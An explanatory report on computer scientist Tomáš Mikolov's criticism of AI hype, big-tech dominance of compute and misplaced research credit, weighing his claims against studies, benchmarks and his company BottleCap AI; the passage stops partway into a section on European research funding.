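# Tomáš Mikolov's criticism of AI hype and of big-tech dominance in AI research

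## Who Mikolov is and where he has stated his views

Tomáš Mikolov (born 1982) is a Czech computer scientist who led the work on word2vec, a 2013 Google method that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. As a doctoral student in Brno, he had built neural networks that predicted text far better than the statistical methods of the time. He worked at Google and Facebook from 2012, returned to the Czech Republic in 2020, and has since become a critic of the field he helped to start.

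Mikolov argues that researchers and companies promote AI ideas well beyond the evidence for them, and that present methods are further from general intelligence than the publicity suggests. He says a few companies dominate research because they own the most compute, meaning the chips and money used to train and run models. He also says credit goes to the wrong work, since reviewers and publicity favour complicated or well-advertised papers over the simple ideas that often came first.

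### Career

Mikolov wrote his first neural network for language in 2006, for his master's thesis at Brno University of Technology. He told Emil Rijcken, in a long interview on a site of the Dutch university TU Delft, that he thought he had invented the idea and did not know researchers had tried similar things in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2010 he spent six months at Johns Hopkins University in the group of Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, and he also worked for a time in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montréal. He finished his doctorate in 2012, after an internship at Microsoft Research, and joined Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, the same year.

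At Google, Mikolov developed word2vec and, by his account in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021), some of the earliest neural machine translation models. He moved to Facebook AI Research in 2014 to study how a machine could learn from communication without explicit rewards. He also worked there on fastText, a successor to word2vec that builds word vectors from parts of words and now covers 157 languages.

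In 2020 he joined CIIRC, the informatics and robotics institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague, to start a new research group. He explained in CIIRC CTU's *Internationally acclaimed expert Tomáš Mikolov coming from Facebook AI to join CIIRC* (2020) that he felt he had seen what there was to see abroad, and that basic research mainly needs good ideas, which people can have anywhere. His own idea was to build "complex systems", in which many simple parts interact and intelligence evolves without anyone specifying it. So he is not sceptical of machine intelligence as such. He told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that for most of his career he had wanted to develop "real AI", and that word2vec and his language models were simplifications of more ambitious projects that failed.

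In 2025 he co-founded BottleCap AI, a Prague company that reduces the compute language models need. On 28 October 2026 the Czech president, Petr Pavel, gave him the Medal of Merit for science and technology, as the journalist Jan Sedlák reported the next day in *Prezident udělil české státní vyznamenání dvěma známým ajťákům*.

### From counting words to neural networks

A language model is a program that learns from a body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. For decades the standard kind was the n-gram model, which counts short sequences. A three-word model estimates the chance that "mat" follows "on the" with one division:

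P(mat | on the) = count("on the mat") / count("on the")

If "on the" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "on the mat" 20 times, the estimated probability that "mat" follows "on the" is 2%. This method takes little computation, and for a long time it was hard to beat. But it uses only the previous few words and treats every word as an unrelated symbol, so a thousand occurrences of "on the sofa" do not raise the estimate for "on the couch". Engineers also have to correct for phrases missing from the training text, which get a count of zero.

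Mikolov used a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. In simplified form:

h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1))

Here x(t) is the current word, h(t−1) is the summary so far, W and U are tables of adjustable numbers (the model's parameters, or weights), and f is a simple squashing function. The network uses the new summary h(t) to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A word from far back can, in principle, still affect the prediction. Because the network represents words as numbers that it adjusts during training, what it learns about "sofa" can carry over to "couch".

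Recurrent networks were hard to train. A network learns by working out how much each weight contributed to an error (the gradient) and changing the weight accordingly. In a recurrent network, that error signal passes back through many steps, and each step multiplies it. A factor of 1.5 over twenty steps makes the signal more than 3,000 times larger, while a factor below one makes it fade. Mikolov recalled that about 90% of his training runs succeeded on a small dataset and roughly 10% on larger ones. He searched for a bug for days before he found that occasional huge gradients were overwriting the weights. He fixed this by capping gradient values at a threshold. He told Rijcken that a mathematician would find the trick horrible, but such gradients were rare and the trick worked.

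To show that the networks were better, he needed a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. He says that most groups at the time tested on private data and kept their code to themselves. So he slightly adjusted a dataset from Johns Hopkins and put it on his website, where it became the standard Penn Treebank test for language models. In 2010 he also published his program's code for anyone to use. The usual score on the test is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Mikolov eventually reached about 70, around half the figure for the n-gram models that served as the baseline. By his account, this remained the best published result for some years. He got it by combining the predictions of several networks, so it is not directly comparable with later scores for single models.

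### How word2vec works

A neural language model produces word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, as a by-product. When Mikolov arrived at Google Brain, several colleagues were training large language models just to obtain these vectors. He thought this was wasteful because, by his estimate, 99.9% of the training time went on parameters unrelated to the vectors. He had already separated learning word vectors from training a language model in his master's thesis. Word2vec uses the same idea, leaving out the full language model and keeping only what is needed to learn the vectors.

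The better-known of its two versions, skip-gram, moves through a text and, for each word, tries to predict the words within a few places on either side. Every word c has a vector v(c) for when it stands in the centre and a second vector u(c) for when it appears as a neighbour. The predicted chance of finding neighbour o near centre word c is

P(o | c) = exp(u(o)·v(c)) / Σ exp(u(w)·v(c))

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Training nudges the vectors so that real neighbours get higher probabilities. "Tea" and "coffee" both occur near "cup", "drink" and "hot", so their vectors end up close together. The other version, continuous bag of words, works in the opposite direction and predicts the centre word from its neighbours.

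Summing over the whole vocabulary is slow because the program would have to do it again at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues proposed a faster substitute, negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). With this method, the program only has to distinguish a real neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random. They also skipped many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which made training faster and improved the vectors. Mikolov says that an early version trained on hundreds of millions of words in a few hours on an ordinary desktop computer, and that it beat an internal Google model that had taken weeks on many machines.

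Word2vec owes much of its fame to the sum "king − man + woman ≈ queen". Suppose each vector had only two entries, one for royalty and one for maleness. King might be (0.9, 0.8), man (0.1, 0.8) and woman (0.1, −0.8). Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives (0.9, −0.8), where one would expect to find queen. Real vectors have hundreds of entries without such labels, but directions in the space often behave similarly for sex, verb tense and plurals. Mikolov found the pattern at Microsoft, before he joined Google. His supervisor, Geoffrey Zweig, called the idea rather silly until Mikolov demonstrated it to him. Mikolov himself says the method does not always work. The program also has to exclude the input words from the possible answers, or it will often return "king".

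Word2vec does not generate text, and it gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a lender. Later models compute a new vector each time a word occurs. Still, the overview *On word embeddings* credits word2vec with making word vectors popular. Mikolov often mentions two systems from 2014 in his complaints about credit. GloVe, from a group at Stanford, is a rival method for producing word vectors. Seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence learning), from Google, uses a neural network to turn one sentence into another, such as its translation.

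### The record of his views

Only a few of Mikolov's public statements exist as full text in English, and this report relies mostly on those. The fullest is the January 2023 interview with Rijcken, which covers all three complaints in Mikolov's own words. Rijcken challenges him at least once, suggesting that his worries about open-sourcing sound like a reason to do less of it. The IEEE Signal Processing Society interview of July 2021 is much shorter and consists of written questions with no follow-up. It is good evidence on his career, the disbelief he met and his dislike of the pressure to publish. The 2020 interview from CIIRC CTU gives his view then of the limits of neural networks. It is also an employer's announcement of a prominent hire, and its introduction places his time at Microsoft after Google, although by his own account it came before.

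Mikolov's most pointed statement about credit is a Facebook post from December 2023, written when NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave its Test of Time Award to the second word2vec paper. Nobody edited the post, and it concerns former colleagues and rivals who remember some of the events differently, so it is much stronger evidence of what he believes than of what happened ten years earlier.

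Mikolov gave a Czech interview to the news site iDNES in December 2018, when he worked at Facebook. It is available in English only through a blogger's summary, alphai.cz's *He Taught Google to Translate*. According to the summary, Mikolov thought that most scientific papers exaggerate somewhat, and he talked about the influence of marketing on AI. The blogger agrees with him and may have made his criticism sound stronger, but the summary suggests that he had these complaints before he returned to Prague.

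His Czech podcasts have no transcripts. They include a debate for Studio N on whether AI is really a breakthrough, recorded at a film festival in Olomouc, and an episode about AI and the metaverse, linked from CIIRC CTU's *Podcast with Tomáš Mikolov*. A third, with the interviewer Čestmír Strakatý, is only partly public. In Strakatý's summary, which CIIRC CTU reprints, Mikolov holds that AI is no threat, that Europe and the Czech Republic lag tragically behind, and that coming home has rather disappointed him. The wording is Strakatý's, and as the host he has reasons to make Mikolov sound sharp.

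There is also an English podcast from his time at Facebook. In *Tomáš Mikolov on word2vec and AI research at Microsoft, Google, Facebook*, Řehůřek briefly summarises it, listing a comparison of the three companies among the topics but not reporting what Mikolov concluded. *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton* (2024) describes his public conversation with Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), but includes only the questions and not Mikolov's answers. Czech trade reports from 2026 are useful for dates and products but contain little about his opinions.

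Much of what Mikolov says in these interviews is from memory, often of events more than ten years old. Some of it can be checked against the public papers, code and benchmark, but other parts rest on his word alone. In 2021 he said that a local professor had called his ideas rubbish and written that neural networks would never do anything useful for language. In 2023 he described the same reviewer as a local linguist, and added that the reviewer had said his results must be fake and had nearly got him thrown out of the doctoral programme. The two versions are compatible, and the core of the story is probably right. But Mikolov's repeating the story does not confirm it, and neither version includes the reviewer's side.

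### Insider and competitor

Mikolov has worked at three of the companies he criticises and has seen how they choose projects and decide what to publish. He also benefited from working at Google. Interest in word2vec took off once Google let him release the code, and he grants that people's curiosity about the company "helped immensely". But his inside knowledge ends in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he is a well-informed outsider on what the leading laboratories do now.

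Since 2025 he has also had a commercial interest in this criticism. BottleCap AI gives away modified models that need less compute and sells services alongside them, according to Sedlák, in *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model* (2026). It benefits if customers believe that big tech companies waste computing power. He was making these complaints years before BottleCap AI existed, so it cannot be the reason he started, but it is a reason for some caution about what he has said since. He also had a stake before 2025, because his group in Prague was working on an alternative to mainstream deep learning, and such groups compete with the mainstream for students, grants and places at conferences. He has a direct interest in the question of credit, because much of the work he thinks the field has undervalued is his own.

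## His case that AI is oversold, and how it has held up

Mikolov complains about hype from both companies and researchers. He says companies advertise AI they have barely built, and researchers adopt fashionable methods without checking whether simpler ones would work as well. He has said much more about researchers.

### Companies and products

His most direct remark about marketing dates from August 2020, when he was a guest on the Czech-language podcast of CzechCrunch, a site about startups and technology. CIIRC CTU's *Czechcrunch podcast* translates the episode's title as "Some startups talk about AI just to be cool", though according to the Czech headline they often do. An editor may have sharpened his words for the headline, which names no startups. Still, the charge was fair at the time. For *The State of AI 2019*, the London investment firm MMC Ventures looked at 2,830 European startups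 that were considered AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI mattered to what they sold.

He does not object to self-promotion as such, and seems to want good work to be marketed better as well as bad work to be marketed less. In the 2018 iDNES interview, as alphai.cz summarises it, he said that Elon Musk is not a scientist but knows how to sell science well. He also complained that Czech scientists have ideas and results but struggle to defend them, and called it "a terrible shame" that people neglect presentation and lose credit for their work.

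Mikolov does not directly discuss ChatGPT, OpenAI or any other laboratory's current products in his English-language interviews, so they don't support citing him as a critic of ChatGPT in particular. He spoke to TU Delft only weeks after ChatGPT came out, and it did not come up. He may well have given an opinion in Czech, for instance in the Studio N debate, but CIIRC CTU's announcement of the debate includes none of his answers.

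Mikolov now has AI products of his own to advertise. According to Sedlák, in *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu*, BottleCap AI has modified Google's Gemma 4 model to use up to 69% fewer tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The average saving is about 39%, with little loss of accuracy. The paid version saves up to 88%, and 62% on average. This is decent practice by the standards he sets for others, because the averages are given alongside the "up to" figures common in advertising, and anyone can download the free model and measure the saving.

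### How a fashion spreads among researchers

In the TU Delft interview, Mikolov complained that a few dominant scientists easily win over junior researchers. The AI community doubles in size every few years, so newcomers always make up a large share of it. If it doubles every three years, at least half of all researchers have joined within the last three. He said the dominant scientists post constantly and have strong opinions on everything, but have not always contributed as much as they like to pretend. In his view, the community then resembles "some sort of a cult", and its members push ideas and models without real evidence that they are worth the effort. He saw the same thing as a student, but considers it a bigger problem now because information spreads faster.

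He also sees a herding culture, and admits that the public code and benchmarks he campaigned for may have strengthened it. A student with a new model has to compete against models that many people have tuned for years. It is much easier to download one of those, change a detail and publish the small gain. When thousands of people do this, the field explores a few ideas thoroughly and neglects the rest. Any mistaken assumption behind the popular ideas then carries over into all the work built on them.

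Mikolov does not name the scientists he has in mind, so nobody can check whether their reputations exceed their work. Researchers may also follow a famous colleague because the colleague's methods work, which looks much like a cult from the outside. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the popular method beats simpler ones in a fair comparison, and Mikolov says many comparisons were not fair.

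### How weak comparisons inflate results

He told TU Delft that he had found "certain people are even cheating" when they reported results. One way to cheat is to compare a new method with a weak baseline. Suppose an older model scores a perplexity of 100 (lower is better) when well tuned and 120 when carelessly tuned. A new model that scores 110 is 10% worse than the well-tuned version, but its inventors can report an improvement of about 8% if they compare it only with the carelessly tuned one.

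Another way is to tune on the test set. Every model has settings that the researcher picks by hand, such as its size or how fast it learns. Researchers are supposed to choose these on separate data, then use the test once. Suppose someone tries twenty settings on the test itself. All twenty are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, but luck typically moves each score by about one point. The best of the twenty will score nearly 82% on average, and the researcher will report a gain of nearly two points that does not exist. Mikolov adds that some people trained their models on the test set, which was rare "but not unheard of".

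He again gives no names or papers, and he is describing language modelling about fifteen years before the interview, when most groups kept their data private. But later studies of one of his examples support him.

### Adversarial networks and topic models

Mikolov's main example of hype is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method for producing images in which two neural networks compete. One of them, the generator G, turns random numbers z into an image. The other, the discriminator D, looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

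E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E means the average over many examples. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this number and the generator's weights to lower it. If the generator became perfect, the discriminator's best output would be one half for every image.

Mikolov said that GANs "seemed incredibly over-hyped". The machine-learning establishment disagrees. NeurIPS gave the original 2014 GAN paper its Test of Time Award in 2024, making an exception to its usual single award to honour the seq2seq paper as well. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) noted that the GAN paper had more than 85,000 citations and called it one of the foundations of generative modelling. The award is good evidence that GANs were influential, which Mikolov never denied. His complaint is that they had more influence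 than their results justified, and an over-hyped method would also be cited many times.

The results are a better test. For about six years, GANs made the most convincing artificial images. Nvidia's StyleGAN, from 2018, produced portraits of non-existent people that many viewers mistook for photographs. The main alternatives at the time produced blurrier images or were far slower. So it is hard to argue that a simpler method did as well for images.

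But many of the announced improvements to GANs were doubtful. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared the original method with later variants, giving each the same amount of tuning. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the original. GANs did worse still in text generation, Mikolov's own field. Massimo Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, compared GANs with ordinary language models, adjusting how much randomness each used when picking words. The ordinary models produced better text for the same amount of variety. Earlier papers had reported that GANs were ahead, largely because they had not made this adjustment to the ordinary models. Both findings fit Mikolov's description closely.

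Diffusion models then replaced GANs as the main way to generate images. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to photographs, and the network learns to predict what was added. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Dhariwal and Nichol, two OpenAI researchers, reported in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) that diffusion models produced better images than GANs on the standard tests. Training is also steadier because a diffusion network has a fixed target. A GAN's generator is trained against a second network that keeps changing, and it often ends up making only the few kinds of picture that the second network accepts as real. GANs still have some uses, mainly because they need only one step to make an image, and engineers also use adversarial training to speed up diffusion models.

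This fits Mikolov's preference for methods that are simple to train. But he made his remark in January 2023, after diffusion models had already prevailed, so it was not a prediction. His verdict seems right about much of the research that followed the 2014 paper, but too harsh on the original idea.

His other example, Latent Dirichlet allocation, is a statistical method from the early 2000s that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. He told TU Delft that, as a student, he was confused by its popularity because it did not seem to work any better than simpler baselines. He does not say which baselines or on what task, so the example rests on little more than his impression. In *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* (2012), Mikolov and Zweig themselves used the method to give their network a summary of the topic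 of the preceding text, and reported a new best result on the Penn Treebank test. A simpler summary of the topic might have worked as well, but the method was clearly useful.

### Hype and progress by late 2026

A company can oversell its current product and still have a much better one next year, so saying that AI is oversold is different from saying that progress will be slow.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%, so a company that advertised its agent as a replacement for freelancers that autumn was overselling badly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported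 a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. The same advertisement would still be an exaggeration, but a much smaller one, since the model falls short on nearly six projects in ten. Mikolov's worry about weak baselines hardly applies here, because the agents are compared with a professional's finished work.

Forecasts from the same period also turned out too cautious. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and the superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) were furthest off, and AI experts also expected too little. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is weak evidence against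 Mikolov's view, since hype can sell products, but test scores are stronger evidence. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This supports Mikolov's point a little, because the people with the most to sell did exaggerate. But anyone who had dismissed their forecasts as marketing and expected little would have been much further off.

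In 2018 Mikolov expected slow progress. He told the Czech interview programme DVTV that we were still a long way from AI and were perhaps doing it all wrong, according to alphai.cz's *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!*. By AI he meant a computer that can communicate like a human. He was waiting for a discovery different enough from current research, and did not believe in "the ant-like work of gradual continuous improvement".

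That view has held up poorly. He gave no date, so nobody can judge it exactly, but ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations with the public four years later, and today's models come at least very close to meeting his own definition. This progress also came mostly from the approach he doubted. Nearly all of these models descend from the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017 and that engineers improved year after year with more data, more compute and better training. Some of the training methods were new ideas, which a defender of Mikolov could count as the discovery he was waiting for, but they built on existing research, and he had expected a break with it.

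His doubts were always about methods and publicity, and he had high hopes for AI itself. In the summer of 2007 he compared text generated by neural language models with text from n-gram models, and found the neural text so much more fluent that he "knew immediately that this was the future". Few people saw this so early, and he was right. In CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý*, the podcast's host says Mikolov does not regard AI as a threat. In 2018 Mikolov granted that a stronger technology brings more risk, but expected AI to be safer than weapons.

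By 2023 his claims were more modest. He told TU Delft that the approaches everyone was extending "might be wrong", and that conferences should offer more than hundreds of modifications of Transformers. He did not forecast a slowdown, so the progress since then does not refute him, but it does weaken his case against herding. He had warned against thousands of people working on variations of one design, and their work produced the fastest progress the field has seen. Mikolov can answer that the neglected ideas might have done better with the same effort, and nobody can rule that out. But so far his own company's models are also modified versions of mainstream ones, from Google, Nvidia and Alibaba.

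## Computing power and the dominance of a few companies

Mikolov blames the neglect of new ideas partly on computing power. He told TU Delft that the group with the most GPUs, the chips researchers use to train neural networks, has a major advantage. Reviewers expect a paper to beat the best published result on a benchmark, and a bigger model with more training usually scores higher. Students with few GPUs may have better ideas, but reviewers reject their papers for falling short of that result.

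Suppose each doubling of compute adds one point to a model's score. A student has an idea that adds three points, while a company with no new idea uses a thousand times as much compute, which is about ten doublings. The company's model scores about seven points higher, and nobody can tell from the scores that the student's idea was better.

Mikolov compares this to an Olympic running race in which some competitors ride bicycles. Even the best runner would lose. The comparison works well for research, where the contest is supposed to show which method is better, but less well for products, because someone who needs a translation does not care whether a clever idea or a large data centre produced it.

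It is hard to check whether reviewers reject better ideas for lack of compute. The closest test is *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. It compares them with 613 rejected or withdrawn papers from ICLR, the only one of the eight that publishes its rejections. The rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the distribution of GPU use was very similar in the two groups. The median accepted paper used four GPUs.

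So a small group can publish at the top conferences, and the strongest version of Mikolov's claim is wrong. But only about one in six papers stated how many GPUs it used. Most of the papers studied or adapted existing models. Only 13% were about pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and those papers used significantly more GPUs. Academics may be publishing so much partly because they have given up on the research that needs the most compute. It is also impossible to tell from GPU counts whether a rejected paper contained the better idea.

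### Google's delay in releasing word2vec

Companies also control what outsiders can use. Mikolov put the first word2vec paper online in January 2013, and six months later hardly anyone had noticed it. He says this was because Google would not let him publish the code, which it saw as a competitive advantage. Senior colleagues told him to stop asking because he would never get approval. People he knew higher up at Google Brain helped him get it, and Google agreed to the release around August 2013. While he waited, he kept making the code shorter and faster.

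This account comes only from Mikolov, and the delay was short. Google had not hidden the method, so anyone could have implemented it from the paper. But interest rose sharply only after the code was released, which suggests that working code mattered more than the description.

According to the United Nations University (UNU), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped revealing details such as training code, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Without those details, outsiders cannot work out how much of a new model's success came from ideas and how much from computing power.

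### A contest with a time limit

Mikolov proposes limiting compute in some benchmark tracks as a remedy. Researchers would submit their code with the paper, and the code would have to train the model on a standard machine within a set number of hours. He did not specify the number.

He credits the idea to Matt Mahoney, an American computer scientist who had already considered such limits for a data-compression contest. Compression is a good test of a language model because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. In theory, a word the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a word it gave 1/1,024 takes ten.

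Mikolov concedes one weakness. A rich group could try a vast number of settings in advance and submit only the best, because the limit applies to each run and not to the number of runs. If scores vary from run to run according to a normal distribution, the expected best of n runs is

best(n) = average + c(n) × standard deviation

where c(4) is about 1.0 and c(100) about 2.5. Suppose a method averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 2. A student who can afford four runs can expect a best score of about 72, and a company that makes 100 runs can expect 75. The company leads by three points with the same idea.

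The advantage grows slowly, though. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 would add less than three more points, so the contest would still be much fairer than one without limits. If the scores vary because of luck, such as the random numbers with which training starts, the organisers can train each entry again and both scores will fall back to about 70. But the company will keep its lead after retraining if it found better settings.

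Another option is to report how much searching each group did. Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed this in *Show Your Work* (2019), with a method for estimating the best score a researcher could expect from a given number of trials. They found several published comparisons in which a different budget would have changed the winner.

Three contests show how such limits work in practice. In the Hutter Prize, which grew out of Mahoney's work, entrants compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text. The program must run within about 50 hours on a single processor core, without a GPU. The program's size counts towards the result, so entrants can't hide a huge trained model inside it. The rules are fair, but they exclude the large networks behind modern AI, and the winning programs have had little influence on those networks.

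The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. A smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers did not limit compute at first, and in 2024 they found that entries using more compute tended to score higher. For 2025 they capped how many times a model could go through the text.

The NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, is closest to Mikolov's proposal. Entrants all use the same machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the least time. They have to show over repeated runs that their method reliably reaches the target. The record fell from 45 minutes to under three by mid-2025. Jordan developed a training method called Muon for these contests, and in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a modified version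 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. This is good evidence for Mikolov, since an idea from a small contest worked at a very large scale.

### How large the gap is

Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to UNU's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the share was already almost 90% in 2024, and that Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the list of notable models, found none from universities that year. Epoch AI chooses models partly by how widely people use them, which favours companies, but the gap is too wide for this criterion to explain.

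In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academic AI researchers what computing hardware they could use for an experiment (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time, and Allen and Taufer add that 85% had no budget to rent more in the cloud. One professor's college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer graphics cards. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so its sample may not be representative. University clusters typically have only a few hundred data-centre GPUs for everyone to share, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US workshop report. That same year, Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

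The gap also widens quickly. Allen and Taufer report that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, the gap grows about 28-fold in two years for a university that buys no new chips.

### Ideas or scale

When deep learning became popular in the mid-2010s, many people attributed its success to faster computers and larger datasets. Mikolov told TU Delft that it also succeeded because researchers had worked out how to use the algorithms correctly. Besides himself, he credits Alex Krizhevsky for images and George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed for speech. He says his old language-model code would beat the techniques of the 1990s by a large margin even on that decade's hardware and datasets.

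A rough calculation suggests he is right, at least on a small test. The Penn Treebank benchmark has about 930,000 words of training text and a vocabulary of 10,000. A small recurrent network that summarizes the preceding words in 100 numbers needs about a million weights to turn those numbers into predictions. Training takes around six operations per weight for each word, so ten passes through the text take about 56 trillion operations. A late-1990s workstation performing 50 million operations a second would finish in about two weeks. A single such network can beat n-gram models, although Mikolov's record score came from combining several.

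His other example, the desktop version of word2vec that beat Google's own model, is weaker evidence against the importance of scale, because Google's model wasted most of its compute. Word2vec was also so efficient that Google could train it on far more text. The word vectors Google released in 2013 were trained on about 100 billion words of news. The simple idea was valuable partly because it reduced the compute needed to scale.

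Rich Sutton made the best-known case for scale in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then more general methods that could use more compute overtook those programs. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

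Mikolov's best work fits this lesson well, since his networks contained no rules of grammar and learned from text alone. According to *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton*, Sutton told the Prague audience in 2024 that hardware had improved enormously while algorithms had seen almost no groundbreaking advances. But Sutton does not think compute is enough either. He objected to products that equate intelligence with the amount of computation, and expected the current approach to reach diminishing returns soon.

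Other researchers have tried to measure how much ideas contribute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute a language model needs to reach the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They considered whether newer methods also gain more from scale, but found this effect negligible.

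Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested made the model less than ten times more efficient in total. They estimated from other studies that the remaining improvements added another factor of less than ten. The total gain for small models was therefore less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

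Their explanation is that some ideas are worth more at larger scales. A language model's error falls with compute C roughly as

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the part that no amount of training removes. An idea that only lowers A saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. An idea that raises α saves a larger proportion as C grows. If α is 20% higher, for instance, every hundredfold increase in the compute spent on the new method multiplies its advantage by about 2.5.

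Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, an improved recurrent network that was standard before it, grew as performance improved. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one. When they extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to an early Transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, out of a 3,360-fold gain from all improvements. They concluded that companies with more compute had gained more from new algorithms than smaller groups had.

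So ideas matter a great deal, but a student with four GPUs would have seen only a fraction of the Transformer's value. This makes the unfairness worse than Mikolov described, because a small group may not be able to tell that its idea is good. It also weakens the case for his remedy, because a contest on small machines would undervalue methods that work best at scale. The Transformer would probably still have stood out in such a contest, since it was already well ahead in the small experiments.

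These results are uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also grant that LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning, which is the weak-baseline problem Mikolov complains about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the methods may favour large scale because the field was scaling up compute while it developed them. If so, researchers who had concentrated on small models might have found different ideas. Nobody has tested this, though Mikolov would probably agree.

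### BottleCap AI as a test

Through his company, BottleCap AI, Mikolov is trying to show in practice that better algorithms can make up for less compute. His co-founder Jaroslav Beck, who helped create the video game Beat Saber, says that most large laboratories compete purely on computing power, while BottleCap AI works on efficient algorithms and tests them on small models. Jarvis AI's *Beck a Mikolov zrychlili lokální AI* (2026) reported that the company raised $7.5 million in January 2026 in its first outside funding round, led by the British fund 20VC. Beck had already invested about 250 million crowns of his own money.

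In September 2025 the company asked the wider community to help make AI radically more efficient. Plutarch (2025), a reader of the Czech site Lupa.cz, replied in *Názory k článku* with code for a model that learns only from the words it predicted worst. He hoped it might run on a single graphics card, but he said it was probably nonsense and gave no results.

BottleCap AI's main public products so far are the ThinkingCap models of 2026. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users pay for the tokens in that reasoning too. The company trains existing models further so that they repeat themselves less and reach the answer sooner. The first ThinkingCap model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, and people had downloaded it more than 300,000 times by 10 July, according to Sedlák's *Český AI model od Mikolova a Becka má přes 300 tisíc stažení*. BottleCap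 AI's *ThinkingCap* page gives an average saving of 50% in reasoning tokens.

Later versions save less on average: Sedlák reported 37% for Qwen 3.8 and, in *Češi vylepšili umělou inteligenci od Nvidie*, just under 23% for Nvidia's Nemotron. These are the company's own measurements, and it has a commercial interest in good results. The savings also depend heavily on the task, ranging from 11% to 66% across benchmarks for Qwen 3.8.

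Even so, the 39% average saving on Google's Gemma 4 is useful. If the compute needed for an answer is proportional to its tokens, the same compute produces about 64% more answers. But the saving comes when people use the model, whereas Mikolov's complaint is mostly about the cost of developing one. Google, Nvidia and Alibaba had already paid to develop their models, and BottleCap AI could improve them only because the companies had released them. ThinkingCap therefore shows that a small company can make a large company's model cheaper to run, but not yet that it can do without one. A better test of that would be a competitive model that BottleCap AI trained from scratch with far less compute.

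### Czech and European research funding

In 2020 Mikolov said basic research mainly needs good ideas, but by 2024 he was more concerned about money. In his conversation with Rich Sutton, he complained that Europe lacks funding for AI, especially compared with the United States and China.

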